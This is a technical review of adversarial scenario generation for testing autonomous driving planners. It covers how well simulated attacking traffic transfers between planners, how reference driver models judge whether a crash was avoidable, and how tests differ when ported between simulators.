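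No policy can see a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, but policies differ in how fast they pass the van. With the same brakes and a half-second delay before braking, a car stops in 4.6 metres from 5 m/s and in 18 metres from 12 m/s. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, only the faster car hits her. If several policies fail in this situation, the weakness they share is their speed past the van.

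### AdvDiffuser: a traffic model with a small attacking part

An adversary might depend less on its source policy if it learned most of its behaviour from ordinary traffic. Xie and colleagues tried this in 2024 with AdvDiffuser, which combines a diffusion model with a smaller reward model. The diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into data through repeated small corrections, learned from nuScenes recordings how groups of vehicles move together. The reward model estimates whether a candidate motion will lead to a collision with the ego vehicle and subtracts a penalty for crashes among the background vehicles. At each correction, the gradient of this estimate pushes the motion towards a higher reward.

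Neither the diffusion model nor the reward model needs a driving policy at first. To pre-train the reward model, the researchers chose a random recorded vehicle as the target and replayed its motion while the diffusion model moved the other vehicles. For each new planner, they adjusted only the reward model, during a short warm-up in which the adversaries drove against that planner. The collision rate rose for every new planner within 90 steps.

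Xie and colleagues compared AdvDiffuser with AdvSim, Strive and Adv-RL. AdvSim and Strive both search with a planner in the loop, but Strive searches the internal representation of a learned traffic model instead of changing vehicles' actions directly. Adv-RL is an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. Its network has the same structure as AdvDiffuser's reward model, but it has no diffusion model to keep its driving realistic. They tested the methods against a rule-based planner and three neural planners: SimNet, TrafficSim, and AdvDiffuser's own diffusion model with the attacking part switched off.

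The rule-based planner is the only target with a published baseline, the 8.45% mentioned earlier. The table gives the planner's collision rate when each method used it directly and when each used a neural surrogate instead. The percentage changes are calculated from these rates.

| Method | Made for the rule-based planner | Transferred from SimNet | Transferred from TrafficSim |
|---|---|---|---|
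| AdvSim | 18.54 | 16.20 (−12.6%) | 15.96 (−13.9%) |
| Strive | 10.33 | 9.56 (−7.5%) | 10.03 (−2.9%) |
| Adv-RL | 10.56 | 10.74 (+1.7%) | 9.62 (−8.9%) |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.03 | 11.03 (0%) | 11.50 (+4.3%) |

AdvDiffuser's collision rate held steady after transfer while the other methods' rates fell slightly, from which the researchers conclude that AdvDiffuser transfers better. But AdvSim, whose rate fell the most, still caused more collisions after transfer than AdvDiffuser did under any condition, so a tester looking for failures in an unfamiliar planner would have found more with AdvSim.

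After subtracting the baseline, AdvSim added 10.1 percentage points when it used the rule-based planner directly, and 7.8 and 7.5 when it used the surrogates, so its transfer ratios are 0.77 and 0.74. These are well above the median of 0.20 in AdvSim's own matrix, although the planners and the test are different. AdvDiffuser's ratios are higher, at 1.00 and 1.18, but it added only 2.6 points when it used the planner directly.

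AdvDiffuser's ratios also depend on a few collisions. Nearly all the published rates correspond to whole numbers of collisions in 426 scenes, so the test probably had that many scenes. If so, the rule-based planner collided in 36 scenes of replayed traffic, 47 when AdvDiffuser attacked it directly, and 47 and 49 after transfer. The direct attack added 11 collisions. With 44 collisions after transfer instead of 47, the ratio would have been 0.73 instead of 1.00, about the same as AdvSim's. For one Adv-RL entry, the paper prints a rise of 4%, but the rates give 1.7%. One of those rates, 10.74%, may be a misprint, because it does not correspond to a whole number of collisions in 426 scenes.

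It is unclear whether the transferred rates were measured before or after the warm-up. If after, the reward model had already trained against the rule-based planner, so a transferred rate close to the direct rate would not be surprising.

The evidence for AdvDiffuser is stronger in the behaviour of the background traffic. The next table shows the percentage of background vehicles that crashed, first in direct attacks on the rule-based planner and then after transfer.

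| Method | Hit the environment, direct | Hit each other, direct | Any crash, from SimNet | Any crash, from TrafficSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed traffic | 16.86 | 0.0 | – | – |
| AdvSim | 16.83 | 0.94 | 17.73 | 17.73 |
| Strive | 16.04 | 0.43 | 16.46 | 16.45 |
| Adv-RL | 21.71 | 5.21 | 29.31 | 30.75 |
| AdvDiffuser | 14.91 | 0.27 | 14.63 | 14.71 |

These figures are less alarming than they look, because even replayed traffic has a rate of almost 17%. Xie and colleagues attribute the high rate of collisions with the environment to roadside parked cars in the original data. Collisions between background vehicles are a better guide. AdvDiffuser caused the fewest of the four methods, about a twentieth as many as Adv-RL. The overall crash rate of Adv-RL's vehicles also rose from 27% in the direct attack to about 30% after transfer. If adversaries crash into things while pursuing the ego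 vehicle, a tester will have trouble arguing that the ego vehicle's own crashes matter.

AdvDiffuser can plan more than ten times a second, so it can respond to the ego vehicle during a run. AdvSim and Strive could not run in real time because their searches must run the planner repeatedly.

### Does similarity between planners explain transfer?

Xie and colleagues link successful attacks to similarity between attacker and target. Their clearest evidence is AdvSim, which starts its search from SimNet's output. With TrafficSim as the surrogate, AdvSim made SimNet collide in 33.33% of scenes and the diffusion planner in 22.54%. Strive and AdvDiffuser made the diffusion planner collide more often than SimNet or TrafficSim.

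Different baseline collision rates could explain why one planner always crashes more than another, but not why the order changes with the attacker. That change is therefore better evidence that similarity between attacker and planner matters than any single collision rate. Most of the differences are small, though. AdvDiffuser caused collisions in two to five more scenes with the diffusion planner than with the next most affected planner. Strive does not fit the similarity explanation well, because it searches TrafficSim's internal representation but produced a lower collision rate with TrafficSim than with the diffusion planner (16.43% against 18.77% using the rule-based surrogate, and 15.49% against 18.08% using SimNet).

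Xie and colleagues describe the rule-based planner as both the least similar target and the most resilient, but its resilience may have little to do with similarity. Under all four methods, adversaries made for the rule-based planner caused more collisions in every neural planner than in the rule-based one. AdvDiffuser's adversaries caused collisions in 11.03% of scenes with the rule-based planner and in 17.14% to 20.19% with the neural ones. This is probably because the neural planners crash more in any traffic. Replaying ordinary traffic to them would have shown whether they do.

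*Off the Rails* offers another test of similarity using DERAIL, an attack that adds slight noise to images so that a planner chooses an unsafe path. For the transfer test, the researchers optimised one noise pattern over many scenes on a source planner, then added it to the other planners' images. The four planners were DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS.

Some of the effect carried over between models in the GTRS family. A pattern made for GTRS-DP reduced GTRS-Dense's driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.086. That is roughly 30% of the reduction of about 0.29 caused by a pattern made for GTRS-Dense itself. The pattern made for GTRS-Dense reduced GTRS-DP's score by 0.067. The third version, GTRS-Aug, was least affected by both patterns, which the researchers attribute to training that had made it more tolerant of altered images. They report almost no transfer between GTRS and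 DiffusionDrive but give no figures for those pairs.

Their explanation is specific to images. The GTRS versions prepare images in the same way and process them with the same type of network. DiffusionDrive uses a different network and shrinks its images to a quarter as many pixels, which distorts the pattern before it reaches the network. *UniAda* (2026) reports weak transfer even between two closely related driving models, CILRS and CILR, for three image attacks made on the first and tried on the second.

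Traffic behaviour probably transfers differently, because a car that cuts in is still there after a planner shrinks its images. Whether a cut-in transfers between two policies depends on whether they leave similar gaps and brake at similar times, and their networks are a poor guide to that. Two different networks may learn the same habits from the same recordings. Conversely, the lead cars in *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent* learned different behaviour against two versions of one formula that differed in a single number.

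Xu and colleagues found that planners from the same period tended to fail in the same traffic scenes. Similar driving or similar networks could explain this, since such planners may share both design and training data. A better test would run two policies through the same ordinary encounters, compare when and how hard they brake, and check whether similar driving predicts transfer better than similar networks do.

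### Newer adversaries on unfamiliar policies

Recent work often adapts the adversary to each target, as in *Evaluation as Evolution*. Xiao and colleagues instead kept a trained adversary fixed while changing the planner. They report the share of collisions that a reference driver would have avoided, which was 88.7% with the original planner and 87.8% and 86.0% with two others. This share doesn't measure how often each planner crashed.

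*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* has the collision rates needed for a comparison. Its method, ADV-0, starts with a network that has learned from recorded traffic to propose paths for a nearby vehicle. Ideally, it would choose among them with probability

$$P(Y \mid X) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(Y \mid X)\, \exp\!\left(-J(\pi, Y)/\tau\right)$$

where $X$ is the map and the initial traffic, $Y$ is the adversary's path, and $J(\pi, Y)$ is the total reward that the ego policy $\pi$ would earn against it. The first factor favours paths that resemble recorded driving. The second favours paths that hurt this particular policy, more strongly when $\tau$ is small. The researchers then fine-tune the network itself so that it proposes harmful paths more often.

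ADV-0 estimates $J$ by comparing each candidate path with the ego vehicle's own recent trajectories in the same scene, because running the policy against every candidate would take too long. For a new scene, it runs the policy once in recorded traffic to obtain a trajectory. An adversary fine-tuned against one policy therefore still uses some information from the next policy it faces.

The researchers fine-tuned six versions of the adversary, each against a policy trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested all six against the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and a policy trained with PPO. The table gives the targets' collision rates as percentages.

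| Adversary | IDM | PPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 19.03 | 16.80 |
| Pre-trained network, path chosen without the target | 18.84 | 12.49 |
| Pre-trained network, path chosen to harm the target | 40.14 | 36.30 |
| Fine-tuned against PPO | 45.09 | 39.12 |
| Fine-tuned against the other five algorithms | 45.61–46.34 | 40.28–41.95 |

Of the six versions of the adversary, the one fine-tuned on the PPO policy caused the fewest collisions against that policy. Dividing the other five versions' results by its result gives transfer ratios between 1.05 and 1.13. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly taught the adversary something general, whereas the researchers claim that it taught the adversary the weaknesses of one particular policy. Collisions are an imperfect measure because the adversary's objective was to reduce the policy's total reward, but four of the other five versions also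 reduced total reward more than the PPO version did.

Most of the effect, however, comes from using the target's own trajectories to choose each path. That step alone raised the PPO policy's collision rate to 36.30%, 19.5 points above its rate in recorded traffic. Fine-tuning added 2.8 to 5.7 points, and only this gain can count as behaviour the adversary learned from one policy and applied to another.

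The gain against IDM is the best evidence of transfer here. IDM is a fixed formula, not a learned policy, and none of the six versions had trained against it, yet fine-tuning raised its collision rate by 5.0 to 6.2 points. The six learned policies are less independent of one another. They learned to drive in the same simulator, so they may well share habits that an adversary could exploit.

### Ways to widen transfer

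A tester can make an adversary less dependent on one driving policy by training it differently. Running it against the target policy is still a transfer test as long as the adversary's learned parameters stay fixed during the test.

The most direct method is to train against several surrogates at once. In the notation of Yang and colleagues' formula, with $n$ surrogate policies, the tester looks for

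$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\pi_A^{(i)}, \pi_E(\theta), S_c)$$

When an adversary is trained on its average score against $n$ surrogate policies, exploiting a habit of one surrogate earns it little from the others. *Off the Rails* recommends this approach for image attacks but does not test it. The adversary can still score well by defeating the easy surrogates and ignoring a difficult one. Training on the lowest of the $n$ scores instead would prevent this. In either case, the tester must keep at least one policy out of training to serve as the target.

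A related method uses a population of policies, made by varying the reaction delay, preferred speed or minimum gap of a single policy. This covers a range of driving habits and takes less work than collecting separate planners, but it can make the adversary too aggressive. In the cut-in example, suppose the population's reaction delays range from 0.3 to 1.5 seconds. The 18-metre cut-in defeats only the policies with delays longer than about one second. To defeat all of them, the adversary must cut in less than 11.3 metres ahead, and only a driver who reacts in under 0.3 seconds could avoid that crash.

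The same applies to training with several surrogates. Rewarding an adversary for defeating every policy favours crashes that no driver could avoid, because those transfer best. The reward therefore needs to exclude them, for example by giving points only when a careful reference driver would have avoided the crash.

Indirect evidence for varied training comes from the opposite problem, in which a driving policy trains against one adversary and then meets another. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) found that policies tended to do best against the scenario generator they had trained with. Those trained on a narrow set of scenarios got worse in unfamiliar ones, while a policy trained with attacks of varying strength coped better. In ADV-0's tests, however, policies trained on scenarios from CAT, an earlier generator, crashed in 31.3% of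 CAT's scenarios, while those trained with ADV-0 crashed in 27.1% of them. If adversaries specialise in a similar way, training against a varied population of policies should help them too, although neither study tested that.

AdvDiffuser and ADV-0 both use a prior, a model of realistic traffic that limits how strange the adversary's driving can be. A prior can rule out odd manoeuvres that only work on one policy. It also leaves the adversary fewer ways to cause a crash, which may be why AdvDiffuser's attacks were so much weaker than AdvSim's. AdvDiffuser and Adv-RL provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison, since Adv-RL lacks the diffusion model. After transfer to the rule-based planner, AdvDiffuser's collision rate was higher than Adv-RL's by 0.3 points from one surrogate and 1.9 from the other, or roughly one scene and eight scenes. The share of background vehicles that crashed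 was about half that of Adv-RL. The prior clearly made the traffic more realistic, but its effect on transfer is much less certain.

Briefly adapting an adversary to the target policy is retraining, so the results don't measure pure transfer. AdvDiffuser does this in its warm-up, which uses the target's responses to change the reward model. ADV-0 doesn't update its network at this stage, but it uses the target's trajectories to select paths, so its full collision rates don't measure pure transfer either. Even choosing the best of several trained adversaries by their results on the target would use information that a transfer test should withhold.

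Adapting an existing adversary to a new driving policy can still save a tester a lot of work, and the benefit is easy to measure. The tester first runs the adversary unchanged against the new policy to measure transfer. They then train it further on that policy, train a new adversary there from scratch, and record both collision rates as the number of training steps grows. If the old adversary reaches a given collision rate after 90 steps and the new one needs thousands, the earlier training was useful even if the unchanged adversary caused no extra collisions.

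## Telling shared weaknesses from unavoidable crashes

Crashes that no driver could avoid, like the one after the 8-metre cut-in, transfer best of all. To interpret a repeated crash, the tester therefore needs to know whether it was avoidable, meaning that a stated reference driver would have avoided it in the same encounter. Together, avoidability and transfer give four cases:

| | Other policies crash too | Other policies cope |
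|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | The policies share a weakness, unless the simulator is at fault | The source policy has a fault of its own |
| Unavoidable | The adversary is too aggressive, and the crashes are no evidence against any policy | Either the reference driver is too weak, or the other policies never got into the same position |

An avoidable crash that doesn't transfer to other policies is still a fault in the policy that crashed. If one planner out of five hits a braking lorry that a careful driver would have avoided, and the other four avoid it in the same situation, their success strengthens the evidence of a fault by confirming that the crash was avoidable.

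The bottom-right case can arise, though it looks contradictory, because a crash is always judged unavoidable from some starting point. In the example of the pedestrian behind the parked van, a reference driver who takes over the faster car as the pedestrian steps out also hits her, so the crash counts as unavoidable even though the slower car stops in time. The faster policy's mistake was driving too fast before the reference driver took over.

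### Searching for an escape path

One way to check whether a crash was avoidable is to look for a path that would have kept the ego vehicle safe. AdvSim and Challenger guaranteed such a path by accepting only attacks that left the recorded human route clear. This rule also excludes attacks that cross the recorded route but are easy for a driver to avoid. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) dropped the restriction. Its method, Strive, creates the crash first and then searches for a path that would have avoided it.

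The attack adjusts the numbers that a learned traffic model turns into the surrounding vehicles' paths. The escape search then keeps those paths fixed and changes the ego vehicle's numbers instead, looking for a path that avoids every collision and is still plausible under the traffic model. If the search fails, the researchers discard the scenario.

Strive's attack raised a rule-based planner's collision rate from 1.2% to 27.4% of scenes, and the search found an escape from 86.8% of the crashes. When the ego vehicle replayed its recorded motion, the collision rate was 43.7% and the search found an escape from 82.4% of the crashes. Collisions from behind were the most likely to have no escape. Rempe and colleagues also built a comparison attack that changes one car's acceleration without using the traffic model. In scenes where both attacks caused a crash, the search found an escape from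 83.5% of Strive's crashes and 73.4% of the comparison attack's.

The search uses the adversary's whole path, which a driver can't know in advance, so it may find an escape that has to begin before the adversary has done anything suspicious. Seyam and colleagues reduced this advantage in their own escape check by adding a reaction delay. A failed search doesn't prove that the crash was unavoidable either, since the optimiser may miss an escape or the traffic model may rate an emergency swerve as implausible.

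However, the search for an escape allows steering, and this mattered for the rule-based planner, which could not change lanes. When Rempe and colleagues tried many settings for it, most of the head-on and rear collisions happened under every setting. The researchers had already removed the scenes without an escape, and they traced the failures to the missing lane change, a weakness shared by all versions of the planner. A tester who replayed those scenes to a dozen versions would see almost perfect transfer and might wrongly conclude that the crashes were unavoidable.

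### Comparing the policy with a reference driver

Regulators are more interested in whether a good driver would have avoided a crash than in whether an escape path existed. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. It forbids these systems from causing any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. Its guidance treats a critical scenario as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" human driver would avoid the crash. The guidance covers a car that cuts in, a car that leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, and a car ahead that brakes suddenly. It also says that automated systems might avoid some crashes that it classes as unpreventable for humans.

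The regulation offers two models of this driver. CC-JP, which comes from the Japanese car industry, brakes fully, but only once the danger is clear. The Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM) starts braking gently when a danger begins to develop. Researchers often add a third model based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS derives the distances that a careful driver should keep from "reasonable" worst-case assumptions about other road users. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the RSS driver brakes as soon as the distances along and across the road are both too short.

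| Model | Reacts when | Delay before braking | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-JP | The other car is over 0.375 m from its lane centre, and a collision is under 2 s away | 1.15 s | Full, at about 7.6 m/s² |
| FSM | The other car is moving into the ego vehicle's path and the gap is too short | 0.75 s | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² in an emergency |
| RSS | The safe distances along and across the road are both violated | An assumed response time | All or nothing |

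The FSM calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The precaution score $P$ rises as the ego vehicle loses the ability to stop comfortably if the other car brakes hard. The critical score $C$ rises as a collision becomes imminent at the current speeds. With the regulation's values, the braking in m/s² is

$$b = \begin{cases} 4 + 2C & \text{if } C > 0 \\ 4P & \text{if } C = 0 \end{cases}$$

The difference in timing can decide whether a crash counts as avoidable. Suppose a car close ahead starts to cut in, moving sideways at 1.5 m/s. The car drifts 0.375 metres in the first 0.25 seconds, and CC-JP starts braking 1.15 seconds later, when the car has moved 2.1 metres sideways. The FSM can start braking 0.75 seconds after the cut-in begins, when the car has moved only 1.1 metres. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), by the FSM's developers, found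 that this kind of anticipation greatly reduces the number of scenarios classed as unpreventable. A tester who uses the FSM can therefore count more of the same policy's crashes as avoidable.

RSS can also be used to assign blame, which differs from avoidability. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) holds a road user responsible for a crash if it broke the RSS rules for a proper response once the situation became unsafe. A driver who cuts in recklessly may be to blame for a crash that the ego vehicle could still have avoided by braking. Avoidability is the more useful criterion for a transfer test, because the aim is to learn about the ego vehicle's policy.

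### CARS with new planners and new roads

Xiao and colleagues applied all three reference drivers to CARS, their adversary that can switch the attack from one vehicle to another. A classifier ranks candidate vehicles on 13 features, such as distance and closing speed. CARS switches only after a new vehicle has ranked first for five steps in a row, so that momentary changes do not interrupt an attack. A diffusion model then generates two seconds of acceleration and turning for the attacker. The model can represent several distinct manoeuvres for the same situation, which a simpler model might blend into one. The researchers trained it on nuScenes, then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning in closed loop against a planner.

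The fine-tuning reward increases as the attacker closes in on the ego vehicle, with a bonus for a collision and a penalty for time taken. The researchers describe their objective as aware of responsibility, but the published reward has no term for a reference driver. After each crash, they check whether it was avoidable. The high share of avoidable crashes probably comes from how the adversary moves. When the researchers restricted the diffusion model to a simpler output, the share of crashes that the FSM could avoid fell from 88.7% to 45.2%, and the attacker exceeded realistic acceleration limits in 27.4% of time steps, up from 0.04%.

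To check whether a crash was avoidable, Xiao and colleagues replayed the adversary's motion unchanged and sent the ego vehicle along its original path, with a reference driver controlling the brakes. They repeated this after replacing the planner, and again after moving to Chinese highways and German roundabouts, without retraining the adversary. The table shows the percentage of crashes that each reference driver avoided. The last column is calculated from the published number of FSM-avoidable crashes.

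| Planner or traffic | FSM | CC-JP | RSS | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner used in training | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 | 408 |
| Simpler diffusion planner | 87.8 | 80.0 | 96.7 | about 180 |
| CTG, a planner with a different design | 86.0 | 80.0 | 92.4 | about 315 |
| Chinese highways | 76.4 | 63.8 | 80.9 | about 470 |
| German roundabouts | 57.5 | 52.0 | 70.7 | about 927 |

The researchers conclude from the first three rows that the adversary remains effective when the planner changes. But these rows give shares of the crashes that happened, which can stay the same even if the adversary causes far fewer crashes. Suppose it causes 100 crashes in 500 runs with the source planner, 90 of them avoidable, and 40 crashes in 500 runs with a new planner, 35 of them avoidable. The avoidable share of crashes barely changes, from 90% to 87.5%, but avoidable crashes fall from 18% to 7% of runs.

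Neither the paper nor its supplement gives collision rates after the swaps, the number of runs behind each row, or a baseline without the adversary, so a transfer ratio cannot be calculated. If each planner faced the same number of runs, total crashes fell by 56% with the simpler diffusion planner and by 23% with CTG. Crashes would then have fallen more with the planner that more closely resembles the one used in training, the opposite of what we would expect if adversarial behaviour transferred better between similar planners. But the totals could also differ because the researchers used fewer runs.

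A reactive adversary might have compensated for an unfamiliar planner by forcing unavoidable crashes, but the steady FSM share suggests that CARS did not. To measure transfer as well, Xiao and colleagues would need to report avoidable crashes per run for each planner, with and without the adversary.

The lower shares on highways and roundabouts are harder to interpret, because the reference drivers may suit some roads better than others. Xiao and colleagues point out that a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to resolve a conflict at a roundabout. In their version of the FSM, the driver brakes only if the other vehicle is fully ahead, moving sideways towards the ego vehicle, and slower than it along the ego vehicle's direction of travel. If a car comes from alongside and never meets these conditions, the replay repeats the original crash and the check classes it as unavoidable. Steering,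 or braking for a car at the side, might therefore have prevented some of the 42.5% of roundabout crashes that the FSM failed to avoid.

### How far to trust the reference drivers

The main objection is that the reference drivers are also models, mostly of braking. If they misrepresent what a careful human would do, the classification of the crashes is wrong too. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested the two models in the UN regulation on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. They reconstructed each event from video and radar and replaced the human driver's braking with each model's response. Without any response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

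CC-JP usually braked later than the human, by a median of 0.5 seconds, and crashed in three events in which the human had not crashed. In all three, the other car moved sideways relatively fast, and CC-JP's delay is the same however fast the other car moves. The FSM never crashed, but it usually braked earlier than the human, by a median of 0.7 seconds. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues warn that a model this cautious may class a crash as preventable when a careful human could not have prevented it.

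The sample favours the humans because it contains only events in which they avoided a crash. The effect is probably small, since only three of the 685 events the sample was drawn from were crashes. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only cut-ins, so it can't show how either model would compare with humans at a roundabout.

Given these findings, the FSM's 88.7% in the CARS results may be too high as an estimate of what careful humans would avoid, and CC-JP's 79.7% may be too low. Xiao and colleagues describe the FSM figure as a lower bound, on the grounds that better braking or steering could avoid some of the remaining crashes. But that bound applies to what some controller could avoid, perhaps one with perfect foresight, rather than to what a careful human would avoid.

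The way they replay the crashes could also make the reference drivers look too good. Their formula for the ego vehicle's speed in the replay is

$$v(t) = \max\left(0,\ v_{\text{policy}}(t) - \sum_{k \le t} a_{\text{ref}}(k)\,\Delta t\right)$$

where $v_{\text{policy}}$ is the speed in the original run, $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference driver's braking and $\Delta t$ is the time step. The formula subtracts the reference driver's braking from a speed that already includes the policy's own braking. If the policy was braking at 4 m/s² and the FSM adds 6 m/s², the replayed car slows at 10 m/s², well beyond the FSM's stated limit. This makes no difference to crashes in which the policy never braked, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. If the combined braking exceeds what the car can do, even the lower-bound argument fails for that crash.

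The replay also repeats the adversary's recorded motion, so the adversary cannot react to the reference driver. If the reference driver slows down, a live adversary might slow too and still hit the ego vehicle. A fairer test would let the trained adversary respond to the reference driver, and it might show that some crashes now counted as avoidable are unavoidable.

Xiao and colleagues compare three reference drivers to answer the objection that CARS mostly produces impossible situations. If it did, they argue, all three models would fail together. With the original planner, however, 73.8% of crashes were avoidable under all three models and only 2.2% under none.

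The 2.2% is weaker evidence than the 73.8% because it depends almost entirely on RSS. RSS avoided 396 of the 408 crashes, and the other two models together added only three more. A reference driver that keeps generous safety distances, as RSS does, brakes early and so avoids many crashes. The 73.8%, or 301 crashes, includes only crashes that CC-JP also avoided, even though CC-JP tends to brake too late. For the remaining 98 crashes, whether the crash counts as avoidable depends on the model. All three models went through the same kind of replay, so their agreement doesn't rule out an error in the replay itself.

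The two kinds of check gave very different results for Strive. Rempe and colleagues found an escape from more than 80% of its crashes, but when Xiao and colleagues ran Strive for comparison, the FSM avoided 7.3% of its crashes, or about 30 out of 411. The escape search can steer and uses information about what is coming, whereas the FSM can only brake, and only after a delay. Xiao and colleagues also used a different planner, and in their tests Strive's vehicles exceeded the limits on realistic motion in 36% of time steps, which may have left little time to brake.

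Neither figure gives the avoidable share of Strive's crashes in general. Running both checks on each crash would tell a tester more. If a late-braking model such as CC-JP avoids the crash in a sound replay, that is good evidence that the policy is at fault. If only the escape search succeeds, the tester should check when the escape has to begin. A swerve that starts after the danger is visible suggests a weakness that a braking model cannot detect, while one that starts earlier relies on knowledge no driver would have.

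## Running the same test in a different simulator

If a crash disappears when the tester changes simulators, either simulator may be at fault, the adversary may have missed the ego vehicle, or the test may give different results each time it runs. The tester therefore has to check whether the scenario was ported correctly and how stable its results are before drawing conclusions from the crashes.

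### Porting a scenario

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ported a test between two commercial simulators, from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC. The system under test was PeVi, which uses a camera and other sensors to warn drivers about pedestrians. The scene was a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right. The researchers removed buildings and shadows to make the scene easier to copy, but porting the test still took considerable work during a two-month research visit.

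The two scenes had different coordinates, so the researchers had to convert the car's position, the pedestrian's direction and the units of speed. Mistakes here are easy to miss. If one simulator measures a car's position at its centre and the other at its rear axle, copying the number moves the car by more than a metre. If one counts sideways distance as positive to the left and the other to the right, a car that should cut in swerves away instead.

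Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, found that in the BeamNG simulator, lane-keeping systems often drifted into the left lane just before the road ended. This did not happen in two other simulators, Udacity and Donkey, possibly because each simulator draws the end of the road differently.

Sensor models differ too. In Borg and colleagues' test, PreScan's pedestrian was a man with swinging arms and Pro-SiVIC's was a woman in different clothes who ran like a sprinter. PeVi might detect one and miss the other even if both followed the same path. A camera-based policy may not work at all on the new images. TCP, a driving network trained in CARLA, failed consistently in all three simulators that Sorokin and colleagues used until they retrained it on images from all three. Training one model on all the images at least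 keeps the policy the same in every test, whereas training a separate copy for each simulator would change the policy along with the simulator.

The simulators also differ in how they time messages. PreScan and PeVi exchange data through shared memory and advance together, whereas Pro-SiVIC sends a message every 40 milliseconds without waiting for PeVi. PeVi's software could not keep up and lost 20% of the messages, which left gaps of 80 milliseconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 1.6 metres in that time. Borg and colleagues therefore ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. They concluded that the losses had not affected the results, since a lost message was nearly identical to the ones around it. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of random gaps but can't remove a delay that occurs in all 20.

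Each simulator also has its own controllers for moving road users. Suppose a tester sets a pedestrian's walking speed to 1.5 m/s. In one simulator she reaches that speed at once, while in the other she accelerates steadily for a second. From then on she is half a second late, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels ten metres. Replaying a recording avoids this delay only if the target simulator places her exactly at the recorded positions instead of using a controller to follow them.

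Collision checks depend on the length of the simulator's time step. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran CARLA with a 0.15-second step, during which a car at 20 m/s moves three metres. If a simulator checks for contact only at the end of each step, it can miss a pedestrian who brushes the corner of the car between checks.

The order of updates within a step matters for the same reason. Some simulators might move the adversary before giving its position to the policy, while others might move it afterwards, which leaves the policy with a position one step old. If the two cars are closing at 10 m/s and a step lasts 0.15 seconds, the gap is then 1.5 metres smaller than the policy's data indicate. Changing the simulator usually also changes the vehicle dynamics model, including the tyres, brakes and delays.

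A tester can catch many of these errors by comparing the adversary's motion in the two simulators before looking at any crashes. *SimFusion* uses three distances for this comparison. The Euclidean distance compares positions at the same moment, dynamic time warping allows one motion to run slower than the other, and the Hausdorff distance compares only the shapes of the paths. An adversary that follows the right path a second late would score almost perfectly on the last two, so the tester needs the Euclidean distance for a cut-in, where timing is critical.

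### The PreScan and Pro-SiVIC replication

After porting the test, Borg and colleagues searched for dangerous encounters in each simulator. A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. It favoured scenarios in which the pedestrian came close to the car or to the area that PeVi monitors, or in which the time to collision was short. The researchers ran the search 40 times in each simulator, for 150 minutes each time, and kept ten scenarios per run.

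This produced 400 critical scenarios from each simulator. A scenario was critical if the car hit the pedestrian, came within a metre of her, or had a time to collision of half a second or less. The researchers counted a critical scenario as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. The PreScan scenarios included 229 violations, and the Pro-SiVIC scenarios included 236.

They then replayed each set in the other simulator. PeVi only warns the driver and never brakes, so any change in the car's motion had to come from the port or the simulator. The first six rows of the table come from the published counts, and the last two are sums of them.

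| Result of the replay | PreScan scenarios in Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Violation in both | 78 | 212 |
| Violation in the source; critical but detected in the target | 45 | 0 |
| Violation in the source; not critical in the target | 106 | 24 |
| Detected in the source; violation in the target | 38 | 0 |
| Detected in both, and still critical | 114 | 64 |
| Detected in the source; not critical in the target | 19 | 100 |
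| **Stayed critical** | 275 (69%) | 276 (69%) |
| **Kept the same safety verdict** | 211 (53%) | 376 (94%) |

About the same number of scenarios stayed critical in each direction, but the safety verdicts changed much less often from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan than from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC. The 94% figure overstates the agreement because it includes 100 scenarios that were safe in Pro-SiVIC because PeVi detected the pedestrian, but safe in PreScan because the encounter was no longer critical. If both the critical encounter and the detection result must repeat, the shares are 48% from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC and 69% from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan.

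These counts also give a transfer ratio for safety violations. The baseline is zero because PeVi can only miss a pedestrian if one is present. Scenarios found in PreScan caused 116 violations in Pro-SiVIC, compared with 236 from scenarios found in Pro-SiVIC itself, a ratio of 0.49. In the other direction, the ratio is 212/229, or 0.93.

Even the 0.49 overstates how repeatable individual failures were, because 38 of the 116 violations in Pro-SiVIC came from scenarios in which PeVi had detected the pedestrian in PreScan. Of the scenarios that were violations in PreScan, 34% were also violations in Pro-SiVIC, compared with 22% of the scenarios that were not violations in PreScan. A violation in PreScan was therefore only weak evidence that the same scenario would produce one in Pro-SiVIC.

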